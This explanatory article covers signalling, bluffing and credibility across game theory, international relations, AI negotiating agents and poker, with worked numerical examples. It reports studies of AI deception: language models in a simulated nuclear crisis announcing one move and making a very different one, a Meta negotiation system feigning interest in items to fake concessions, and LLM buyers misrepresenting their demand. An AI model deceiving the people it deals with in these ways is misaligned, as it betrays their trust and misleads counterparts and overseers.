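# How AI Systems and People Judge Each Other's Bluffs: Signalling, Credibility and Recursive Theory of Mind

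## Bluffs, signals and guesses about other minds

In game theory, a signal is a statement or act meant to change what another party believes about the sender's intentions or strength. Economists have used the idea since the 1970s, when Michael Spence applied it to explain why workers might pay for a degree even if it added nothing to their skills. Scholars of international politics apply it to threats between states. In both fields, strong and weak senders can often send the same signal, so the receiver has to judge how likely the sender is to mean it this time. Some AI systems now have to make that judgement about people, while those people make guesses about the AI.

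Suppose a retailer buys biscuits through an AI purchasing agent, a program that reads and answers suppliers' messages. A supplier's sales manager writes that the retailer must accept a higher price by Friday or deliveries will stop. The agent can yield, which costs the retailer $30,000, or stand firm, which costs nothing if deliveries continue and $50,000 in lost sales if they stop.

Her message is the signal. Her type is whether she is resolved, meaning that she would rather lose the account than back down. She knows her type, but the agent doesn't. If she has already decided to keep delivering and threatens to stop anyway, she is bluffing. Over-signalling is a broader term for signalling more strength or resolve than one has or acts on. A manager who threatens every customer every spring, because people in her trade talk that way, over-signals without quite lying. She can also exceed her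 signal, by announcing that she will hold back one product and then holding back all of them.

Both kinds of gap appear in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which simulated a nuclear crisis with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, playing both leaders. Every turn, each model announced a move and separately chose its real one. Payne scored the moves on a ladder that ended at 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over-signalled by announcing a move scored at 350 and making one scored at 80. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 announced 175 and then went to 850.

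The purchasing agent's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, or here the lowest expected cost, given its belief about the manager, meaning the probability it assigns to her being resolved. Standing firm has an expected cost of $50,000 multiplied by that probability, while yielding costs $30,000 whatever her type. The two costs are equal at 60%, so the agent should yield if the probability is higher and stand firm if it is lower.

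### How far a threat should move the estimate

Suppose that 40% of the managers the agent deals with are resolved, and that these always threaten. The other 60% are unresolved and threaten anyway with probability b, the bluff rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, divides the threats that come from resolved managers by all the threats that arrive:

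chance of resolve after a threat = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6b)

Suppose 40 of 100 managers are resolved, and all 40 threaten. If 10% of the 60 unresolved managers bluff, six more threaten, so 40 of the 46 threats are real.

| Bluff rate b | Threats per 100 managers | Chance that a threat is real | Average cost of standing firm | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 87% | $43,500 | Yield |
| 0.5 | 70 | 57% | $28,600 | Stand firm |
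| 1 | 100 | 40% | $20,000 | Stand firm |

In the bottom row, every manager sends the threat, so it carries no information and the agent's estimate stays at the initial 40%. Writing a threat takes the manager no effort, so how much the agent learns from it depends heavily on b. The agent would learn more from a costly signal, one that most bluffers would not find worth sending.

The same words therefore mean different things from different people, and an agent that ignores this loses money. Suppose one manager bluffs at a rate of 10% and another at 100%, and the agent applies the average, 55%, to both. It then estimates a 55% chance of resolve after any threat and stands firm against both managers. Standing firm is right against the habitual bluffer, but against the mostly honest manager it costs about $13,500 more per threat, on average, than yielding.

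The calculation assumes that only unresolved managers misrepresent themselves. That seems reasonable, since a resolved manager gains nothing here by looking weak, and there is some evidence of a similar asymmetry when language models bargain with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 supply-chain experiment, each buyer had either high or low demand, which was private information. High-demand buyers, from whom a seller can extract more, posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns on average. Low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3% of their turns and truthfully conveyed their type in 64.7%. A language model produced these labels by reading the buyers' messages and private reasoning, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between them.

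Some negotiating agents carry out the Bayesian update explicitly. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses campsite negotiations in which two people divide food, water and firewood. Each person privately ranks the three goods, so the other side could hold any of six rankings. A language model scores how well the conversation so far fits each ranking, Bayes' rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent uses those probabilities to decide whether to accept, reject or propose. The scores correspond to b in the threat example, since they measure how likely each type would be to talk this way. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, also hides the counterpart's type but leaves each agent to infer it from prices and wording by any method.

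### When the sender knows how the agent reads threats

The table treats the bluff rate as a fixed fact about a person. That may be close enough if the manager threatens out of habit, but a deliberate bluffer decides how often to bluff by considering what it gets her.

The same numbers can describe one manager over many disputes, in 40% of which she is resolved. From watching her, the agent has correctly estimated her bluff rate at 10%, and it yields whenever she threatens. Eventually she notices that a short threatening message is worth $30,000. She starts sending it when she is not resolved as well, and her bluff rate climbs towards 100%. The agent's records were accurate when it compiled them, but they now lead it to yield to threats that are real only 40% of the time. If the agent then catches on and stands firm, her bluffs fail and damage her standing, so she bluffs less and her threats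 eventually become credible again.

This mutual adjustment can settle at an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. In the example, she would bluff in about 44% of the disputes where she is unresolved. At that rate, 60% of her threats are real, and the agent does equally well by yielding or standing firm. The agent would yield just often enough that her bluffs gain her nothing on average. A real sales manager may not behave this way, and an agent that assumes she does will misjudge her if she bluffs out of temper or never bluffs.

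A selling agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) uses the same kind of balance to decide how often to bluff. (GLEE is a collection of economic games played in words.) The agent always recommends a high-quality product, and it recommends a low-quality one at the rate that leaves a buyer indifferent between buying and passing. The formula assumes that the buyer knows how often the seller bluffs. A human buyer can at best estimate this roughly, and the seller can only roughly guess the buyer's estimate.

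### Orders of theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, divide it into orders according to how many mental states sit inside one another. From the purchasing agent's side, the example gives one sentence for each:

- Zero-order, which looks only at behaviour: "She threatened in March and then delivered."
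- First-order: "She intends to go on delivering."
- Second-order: "She believes that the agent expects her to stop."
- Third-order: "She believes that the agent thinks she expects it to yield."

Formal models of nested reasoning continue the series without limit, but second-order reasoning matters most for the threat problem. The agent can count the manager's past threats, and how many she carried out, without reasoning about minds. To predict that she will bluff more once she sees that her threats work, the agent needs some account of what she believes about it.

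In one small experiment, people seemed to adjust to how deeply a machine reasoned. De Weerd and colleagues had 27 students at the University of Groningen bargain with computer agents in Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips to reach a goal square and don't know each other's goal. Each student played three blocks of eight games, one each against a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order agent. The students knew they were playing against a computer, but nobody told them that its depth of reasoning changed between blocks.

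A separate third-order agent watched the offers and estimated which order of reasoning they most resembled. The students' offers looked significantly more second-order when they played against the second-order agent, and this shift came within a few games. On average, students finished 60 points ahead of the zero-order agent and 50 behind the first-order agent, in a game where reaching the goal earned a bonus of 500. Their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's. The likely reason, according to De Weerd and colleagues, is that the simpler agents make offers they expect the other player to accept, whereas the second-order agent often makes an offer to change what the other player believes and does next.

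These games involved trades, so there were no threats to bluff about, and the measure of depth is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The agents also started each game afresh, so they never learned a particular student's habits. Still, the result is a problem for any plan to estimate a person's bluff rate once and then rely on it, since the students changed how they bargained in response to how the machine bargained.

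### Where AI systems meet the problem

Purchasing agents roughly like the one in the example already exist. According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), Walmart uses a negotiation agent from Pactum, though the only source for this is Pactum's own website, where the company says its bots have extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Duvo.ai, a European firm, answers suppliers on a retailer's behalf and accepts or rejects their price proposals product by product. If a supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers, Duvo.ai alerts the retailer and a person takes over. Its chief executive, Tomas Cupr, told Modern Retail that nobody should expect the process to be fully autonomous. With Duvo.ai, the sales manager's threat would probably go to a human buyer, which suggests that software vendors don't yet trust their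 agents with this kind of message.

Other trials put AI on both sides. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a week-long marketplace in its San Francisco office, where Claude agents bought, sold and haggled for employees. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reports that 69 agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in the round that counted. The employees stayed out of the haggling, so the trial is evidence that agents can strike bargains with each other, but it provides little evidence of how well one would read a person's bluff.

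Some designers already expect people and programs to behave differently. The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) offers at least 37% of the sum to a human, 26% to another AI agent, and 32% when it can't tell which it faces. The stated reason is that people reject lopsided splits even when they lose money by doing so. People also adjust their offers. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), they offered less when they knew that an AI would decide whether to accept.

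AI systems have learned to bluff in games against people without being designed to. In 2017 a research team at Meta trained a system to play a negotiation game with human participants. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that the system learned to feign interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up as a pretended concession. Like the purchasing agent in the example, the human player had to weigh a claim with no direct way to check it.

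A third setting is a crisis in which an AI system would advise a leader on how far to believe another leader's threat, leaving the decision to the leader. Payne writes that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries are already exploring how AI might support human judgement in such crises. In his simulation, however, every threat came from a language model. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, with no people involved.

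## What makes a threat or promise believable

In the biscuit dispute, writing the threat required no sacrifice, so a sales manager who was unwilling to carry it out could have written the same one. Words that require no sacrifice can still carry information if the two sides want similar things. When they don't, the sender has to do something that a bluffer would not find worth doing to be believed.

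### What free words can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that costs nothing, binds no one and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much of it a rational receiver can believe. In their model, the sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

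A friendlier version of the biscuit dispute shows why. The supplier's costs have risen by somewhere between 0% and 10%, with every value equally likely, and only the manager knows the figure. The purchasing agent wants to raise the price by exactly as much as costs rose. The manager wants to raise it by one percentage point more, but a larger rise would make shoppers switch to another brand. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual price rise and the one it wants.

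If the agent believed exact figures, a manager whose costs had risen by 4% would claim 5%. The agent would learn to subtract a point, she would start adding two, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. She can still credibly call the rise "small" (under 3%) or "large" (over 3%). If she says "small", the agent grants 1.5%, its best guess for a rise between 0% and 3%. If she says "large", it grants 6.5%, the middle of the range from 3% to 10%.

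A manager whose costs rose by exactly 3% would like 4%, and both answers miss that by 2.5 points. If her costs rose by only 2%, she would like 3%. The honest answer falls short of that by 1.5 points, while the only lie available to her overshoots it by 3.5, so she tells the truth.

The same reasoning fixes the width of every interval. At a dividing line, the price rise the manager wants must be midway between the agent's two answers, so each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want. If that gap is one point, two intervals of 3 and 7 points fill the 10-point range. Three intervals would not fit, because they would need more than 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 points.

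| Gap between what the two sides want | Messages that stay credible | Dividing lines | Agent's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points or more | 1, which conveys nothing | none | 2.9 points |
| 1 point | 2 | 3% | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 points | 3 | 1.3%, 4.7% | 1.3 points |
| 0.2 points | 5 | 0.4%, 1.6%, 3.6%, 6.4% | 0.8 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The table fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that talk is more informative when preferences are more alike. The intervals are widest at the top, so a manager who wants a higher price can be fairly precise about a small cost increase but only vague about a large one.

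A threat to stop deliveries lacks this safeguard. A manager who wouldn't carry it out still wants the agent to yield, however weak she is, and no exaggeration of her resolve would work against her. In a one-off dispute over a single issue, her words alone therefore convey nothing. *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2011) shows that words alone can convey resolve when two issues are at stake. Intuitively, if the manager wants faster payment as well as her price, she can say which matters more to her. Insisting on the price weakens her bargaining position on payment, so managers with different priorities no longer all want to send the same message.

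### Signals that cost a bluffer too much

When words alone aren't believed, a sender can gain credibility by giving something up. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added to the 1982 model a second channel on which misreporting carries a penalty, and found that as the penalty shrinks the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. The penalty needed for credibility depends on what the bluffer stands to gain.

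Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gave the standard answer. Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive she will be. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker one half, counting effort as well as money. Education doesn't affect productivity in this example. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

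A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, where y* is the education threshold. She skips education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it. She studies if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and makes the employer's beliefs correct.

At y* = 1.5, for instance, a less productive worker who studied would get 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive one would get 1.25. If the threshold falls to 0.8, less productive workers can get 1.2 by studying, so they all study and employers can no longer use the degree to tell the two groups apart. At 2.5 nobody studies, because even the more productive workers would get only 0.75.

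A signal meets the separating condition if sending it would leave a bluffer worse off, even when she is believed, but would leave a sincere sender who is believed better off.

In the biscuit dispute, the manager could hold back a week's deliveries before her deadline. A manager who is resolved because she has other customers would sell them most of the batch and lose $10,000. An unresolved manager has no other customers, so the biscuits would go stale and she would lose $40,000. If the agent yielded, the unresolved manager would gain $30,000, which wouldn't cover her loss. The resolved manager might gain $20,000, the difference between selling at the higher price and losing the account, which would leave her $10,000 ahead. Only the resolved manager would therefore hold back a week's deliveries, so the agent should yield if she does. Holding back half a week's deliveries would cost the unresolved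 manager only $20,000, less than the $30,000 she stands to gain, so she would do it too.

Honest senders can end up worse off when they have to prove themselves. Spence pointed out that infinitely many education thresholds work equally well for the employer, but a higher one leaves the more productive workers worse off. In his model, if 20% of workers are less productive and nobody studies, everyone earns the average, 1.8. With a threshold of 1.5, the more productive workers study to prove their productivity and are left with 1.25 after education costs.

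Once receivers expect strong senders to send such costly signals, they can take the absence of one as evidence of weakness, as Slantchev notes in *Feigning Weakness*. A state that expects to fight may want to look weak so that its opponent prepares less. The assumption that only weak senders misrepresent themselves seemed reasonable for the sales manager, but it is less safe in a military crisis.

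### Commitment, risk and irrationality

Carrying out some threats would hurt the sender so much that nobody expects her to do it, whatever her type. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). His central idea was that a sender can gain from commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has good reason to expect it to fight.

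*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a lecture outline, lists other ways to make a commitment believable. A negotiator can delegate to someone who has no authority to concede, or leave the other side with the last chance to avoid an outcome that is bad for both. The sales manager could contract to sell Friday's biscuits to another buyer unless the retailer accepts her price by Thursday. She would then have to persuade the agent only that the contract exists, not that she wants to stop deliveries.

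The agent has to learn of the contract in time and still be free to yield. If the retailer has already removed the agent's authority to accept price rises, deliveries will stop even though both companies would have preferred a deal.

Schelling observed that a promise burdens the person who made it when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If the manager offers to hold the new price for a year, her temptation to break her word begins once the agent has accepted. Every threat also contains a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. The agent has no reason to yield on Friday if it expects her to stop deliveries anyway.

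Nuclear threats were Schelling's hardest case, because carrying one out could destroy both sides. He argued that a government can instead threaten to raise the risk of a disaster it would never choose, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose the disaster would be a loss of 1,000 for each side. Nobody will believe that a government would cause it on purpose for a stake worth 50. But a military move with a 2% chance of causing it has an expected loss of only 20. A government that values the stake at 50 might accept that risk to win it, while one that values it at 10 would not. The risk therefore works as a signal in the same way as education in Spence's model, because the less resolved side is less willing to bear it.

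Schelling also described the rationality of irrationality, the idea that seeming irrational can be an advantage. A threat that no calculating person would carry out becomes believable if the sender seems unable or unwilling to weigh the consequences. Some language models make themselves seem unpredictable in this way in simulated crises. But people also doubt the promises of someone who seems indifferent to consequences, including a promise not to attack those who comply.

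### Signals that senders can fake and evidence they can't

Senders arrange commitments and costs in order to be believed, but receivers can also look for evidence that the sender did not arrange. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), separated signals, which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest person, from indices, which observers believe are hard to fake because they are tied to the sender's real strength or intentions. Spence borrowed the two terms for the job market, using "signals" for characteristics an applicant can change, such as education, and "indices" for those an applicant cannot, such as age.

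The manager's Friday deadline is a signal in this sense. The number of lorries she has booked for next week is closer to an index, because she books them to deliver biscuits, whatever the agent thinks. The bookings stay informative only while she doesn't know the agent is looking at them. If she finds out, she can cancel the lorries on Wednesday and rebook them on Friday. The agent then has to work out how much a bluffer would lose by cancelling, which is the separating condition again.

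Receivers ought to discount signals that look easy to fake, so Jervis was puzzled by how much governments rely on them in international relations. He wrote that President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were easy to make and did little for the American military position. He also thought the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 could have been a bluff.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders use. Leaders sink costs by spending money at the outset that they can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. They tie their hands by creating a cost that they bear only if they back down. The usual example is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for abandoning a public threat. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

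A simplified example shows how bluffing can fail. Two leaders would each be certain to win a war over some territory, at a cost of 50. The leader who values the territory at 90 would fight for it, but the one who values it at 40 would not.

A leader can show resolve by sinking costs, which means throwing away something of value. If a leader has to throw away 45 to be believed, only a resolved leader will send the signal, because doing so avoids a war that would have cost 50. A less resolved leader would be giving up 45 for territory worth 40.

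*Tying hands.* The less resolved leader makes a public threat and would lose 20 at home by backing down. Fighting would lose only 10 (40 − 50), so this leader will fight if challenged. The threat is no longer a bluff, because making it publicly changed which option the leader prefers.

A weaker announcement, with a penalty of only 5 for backing down, would leave the leader preferring to back down. The rival can work this out, and it also knows that a resolved leader would have been willing to make the stronger announcement, because a leader who never backs down never incurs the penalty. The weaker announcement therefore reveals a lack of resolve, and no leader gains by making it.

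Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it makes war more likely. In the example, the resolved leader loses 45 by sinking costs but nothing by making a public threat that works. The extra risk comes from leaders like the less resolved one, who commit themselves to a war they would otherwise have avoided and then meet a rival who doesn't yield.

Real leaders do sometimes bluff, and Fearon called it a puzzle that his logic doesn't operate in every case. Part of the answer may be that few real signals are of only one kind. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) models mobilisation as both kinds at once, because the government pays for it whatever happens and it also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. In that model, bluffing is possible in equilibrium. Bluffing can also survive where senders can't choose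 the size of the signal. For example, if every threat is the same short email, a manager who means it can't send a larger signal than a bluffer.

### Two more kinds of cost, and a test on people

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these two distinctions give four combinations. The other two are instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs are future costs that the sender bears whether or not it carries out the threat, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year. Reducible costs are incurred in advance, but the sender recovers them by following through. For example, a state that has already bought weapons for a war will find the war cheaper to fight.

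Reducible costs could explain part of Jervis's puzzle. When Kennedy announced the blockade, he also announced that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantanamo. Their departure lowered the human cost of a war without improving his chances in battle. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report, along with news of a higher American nuclear alert and a possible invasion, just before he decided to write his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement, so nobody can say how much the hospital order influenced him.

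Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. The text described one kind of cost and set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | What X pays | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 2 | Score at cost 10 |
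|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | A sum now, never recovered | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | A sum later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | A sum over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | A sum now, recovered if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats clearly more credible than free ones for every kind of cost except instalments, where the difference could easily be chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, low-cost threats scored slightly below free ones, but this could also be chance. Quek reads the lack of any gain as support for Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal reveals the sender's lack of resolve.

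The first column of scores is a reason for caution. At cost 0, all four descriptions are economically the same, since X pays nothing and gets nothing back, yet their average scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference is larger than the effect of a high tied-hands cost, so the wording of a threat seems to have mattered about as much as its cost.

The respondents were also only reading about a dispute. In an earlier experiment by Quek (2016), people played a signalling game for money. Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink a cost, as theory predicts. Receivers were just as likely to give way without the costly signal as with it, and about half gave way to a threat that had cost nothing. The cost in that game was low, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a sender can pay for a signal and gain nothing from it.

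### Whether past conduct counts

Spence thought of signalling costs as a substitute for reputation, because job applicants meet an employer only once. Senders who deal with the same people repeatedly, such as governments or the sales manager who returns every spring, also have a reputation for reliability to protect. Political scientists disagree about how much this reputation affects whether a threat or promise is believed.

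Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), drew on psychology to argue that backing down rarely gives a state a reputation for weakness among its adversaries. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances, so leaders conclude that an adversary that stands firm is stubborn and that one that backs down had no choice. His evidence came from the crises before the First World War.

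In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from records of how governments discussed each other's threats. He found that they judged threats mostly by present power and interests. In the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines pass, but American and British officials did not start to treat his threats as empty.

By contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), analysed a large number of disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down were more likely to be challenged afterwards. Their data can't show what leaders were thinking. Mercer and Press studied leaders' discussions, but in only a few cases.

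Past crises are also a poor test of whether credible threats deter because, as Fearon (2002) explains, they are an unrepresentative sample. A state with a firm reputation deters many challengers before any crisis starts, so those cases never enter the record. The challengers who do appear mostly doubted the threat already or were determined to go ahead anyway. A historian who studies only them will probably underestimate the effect of reputation.

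Scholars also disagree about how much audience costs matter. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders avoid threats that would bind them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and, as Quek reports, found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

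Survey experiments, beginning with Michael Tomz's in 2007, have found that members of the public disapprove of leaders who make empty threats, but the leaders in those experiments were imaginary. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fitted a game-theoretic model to real disputes, treating each ordered pair of countries separately. Raising a country's audience costs made it stand firm more often in 78% of the pairs and made its opponent concede more often in 75%. The estimates also implied that higher audience costs encourage a country to start conflicts, contrary to earlier statistical work. These results describe behaviour in the fitted model, so they depend on the assumption that governments play the model's equilibrium.

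Both sides may be partly right. If leaders know that an empty threat would harm them badly, they will seldom make one, and historians will seldom find a leader who was harmed that way. The purchasing agent should count how many of the manager's past threats she carried out. It should also look at her current situation, as Press found governments do, and check, for instance, whether she has another buyer this year.

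### What the receiver has to know

All these arguments assume that the receiver knows what the signal costs. When the sales manager held back a week's deliveries, her signal worked because the agent knew that a bluffer would lose $40,000. If the agent thinks the biscuits would keep and that a bluffer would lose only $15,000, it has no reason to take the signal as proof. It may then stand firm against a manager who is not bluffing, and lose $50,000 in sales.

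Spence explained how receivers could learn such things. In his model, employers hire many people, see how they perform and correct their beliefs until new hires perform as expected. An agent that deals with thousands of suppliers could learn in the same way, as long as it later finds out who was bluffing. A president facing a nuclear threat, however, has only a few cases to learn from.

Signalling also requires receivers who are hard to fool. *You can't signal to rubes*, a forum post, criticises people who use "signalling" for any behaviour that tricks the gullible into thinking well of someone. If a receiver believes every threat, a sender who means it has no reason to do anything more to prove it. People often misread signals even when they try hard not to.

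In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four cost mechanisms to AI policy. A government or company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can sink costs in testing facilities, accept instalment costs by agreeing to continuing checks on its chips, or take on reducible costs by investing in models whose workings people can interpret. *Decoding Intentions* warns that officials may misread such signals if they don't know the technology, and that companies and governments may think about the costs differently.

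The senders in those examples are organisations that own money and last over time, and voters or customers can punish them. It is much less clear what counts as a loss to an AI agent that sends a threat itself, since its operator can copy, reset or retrain it.

When an AI purchasing agent spends money to show resolve, the retailer pays. The spending can still distinguish a resolved retailer from an unresolved one, but the supplier learns something only about the retailer's resolve, not about any resolve in the software. A similar problem arises when drones replace soldiers. Soldiers stationed on an ally's border make a promise of defence more believable partly because their deaths would make it hard for their government to stay out of a war. Losing a few drones would put much less pressure on the government.

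A reputation for bluffing matters less if the sender can shed it. An operator can withdraw an agent that suppliers have stopped believing and start a new one under another name, much as a disgraced trader might open a new company. Copying an agent can make its reputation harder to shed. If a thousand other suppliers know they are dealing with copies of the same agent, one exposed bluff may damage its credibility with all of them. If the bluff won $30,000 from one supplier but each of the others then charges $100 more, the extra charges total $100,000 and outweigh the gain.

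An AI agent's commitments are less believable if its operator can retrain it or change its instructions. If a retailer's agent tells a supplier that it will never accept a price rise after Friday, the retailer can undo that commitment by changing the agent's instructions. The retailer could publish the agent's rules and give up the power to alter them, which would remove its option to back down, like burning a bridge in Schelling's sense. But the supplier would need a way to check that the agent was using the published rules. It would be easier for the retailer to sign a contract or put down a deposit that it forfeits if the agent breaks its word, because resetting the agent would not recover the deposit.

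## How often to bluff, and how to exploit someone who bluffs too much

The purchasing agent in the biscuit dispute had to estimate what a bluff was worth to the sales manager, but poker players can see the stakes in the chips on the table. In simple situations, they can calculate exactly how often to bluff and how often to call. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have used poker to study how a program can profit from an opponent who bluffs too often.

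### The last bet of a hand

Suppose two players have built a pot of 100 chips, and one of them can make a last bet. The bettor's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and the bettor knows which it is. The caller's hand beats only a bluff. If the bettor checks (declines to bet), the better hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets 100, the caller must either fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

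Let P be the pot, B the bet and x the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand, so it breaks even when:

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B/(P + 2B)

The caller does best by calling every time if the bettor bluffs more than this, and by folding every time if the bettor bluffs less.

The right calling frequency depends on what a bluff earns. A bluff wins P if the caller folds and loses B if the caller calls. If c is the probability of a call, bluffing breaks even when:

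(1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P/(P + B)

With a pot and a bet of 100 each, one third of the bets should be bluffs and the caller should call half the time. Other bet sizes give other frequencies:

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often to call |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 67% |
| 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 200 | 40% | 33% |

A bettor can bluff with a larger share of their bets when the bets are bigger, because the caller risks more to see their cards. The same calculation applies to the biscuit dispute. Standing firm risked an extra $20,000 to save $30,000, so in equilibrium 40% of threats were bluffs.

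The bluff rate is the share of weak hands that the bettor bets, which differs from the share of bets that are bluffs. In this example, the bettor always bets strong hands, and strong and weak hands are equally common, so the bettor needs a bluff rate of 50% to make one bet in three a bluff.

### The price of playing safe

If the bettor starts betting every weak hand, half of all bets are bluffs. A call is then equally likely to win 200 or lose 100, an average gain of 50, so the caller should always call. But if the bettor notices and stops bluffing, they bet only winning hands, and every call loses 100.

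The next table gives the caller's average winnings per deal, including deals in which the bettor checks a weak hand and the caller takes the pot.

| Caller's strategy | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor bluffs with half the weak hands | Bettor bluffs with every weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Call half the time | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always call | 0 | 25 | 50 |

The equilibrium strategy is to call half the time. It is safe because it wins 25 however often the bettor bluffs, but it doesn't exploit someone who bluffs too much. Calling every time exploits that bettor, winning 25 more than the equilibrium strategy if they always bluff, but it wins 25 less against a bettor who never bluffs.

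The same thing happens in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single bet, analysed by Harold Kuhn in 1950. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated that an equilibrium strategy there wins nothing on average from either a "maniac" that always bluffs with the worst card or a "nit" that never bluffs. The best reply to either would win a quarter of a chip per hand. In Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, equilibrium play wins 0.37 chips per hand from a maniac that raises 95% of the time, but the best reply would win 2.37.

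Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, separate two kinds of error. An expected-value mistake, such as folding a hand that is certain to win, loses money even to an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is a sensible action taken at the wrong rate, such as bluffing with every weak hand, and it loses no money until the opponent changes strategy to exploit it.

### Three ways to manage the risk

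Bayesian opponent modelling prioritises exploiting the opponent. In *Bayes' Bluff* (2005), Finnegan Southey and colleagues gave a poker program a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. The program updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every hand, then plays whatever earns the most on average given the updated probabilities. This is the best it can do if the prior is right and the opponent doesn't change strategy, but it has no protection against an opponent who bluffs early to attract calls later.

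For example, a program might assign equal probability to its opponent being a cautious bettor, who bluffs on 20% of bets, or a loose one, who bluffs on 50%. It then estimates that 35% of bets are bluffs, so calling a 100-chip bet into a 100-chip pot earns 5 chips on average. It calls and sees a strong hand. The probability that the bettor is loose drops from 50% to 38% and the expected share of bluffs to 32%, so the program should now fold. But in ordinary poker a player who folds doesn't see the other's cards, so the program may never get evidence that its one call was unlucky. One remedy that Southey and colleagues tried was to pick a single plausible opponent at random, weighted by its probability, and play the best reply to it. The program then keeps making some calls it would otherwise avoid and learns from them.

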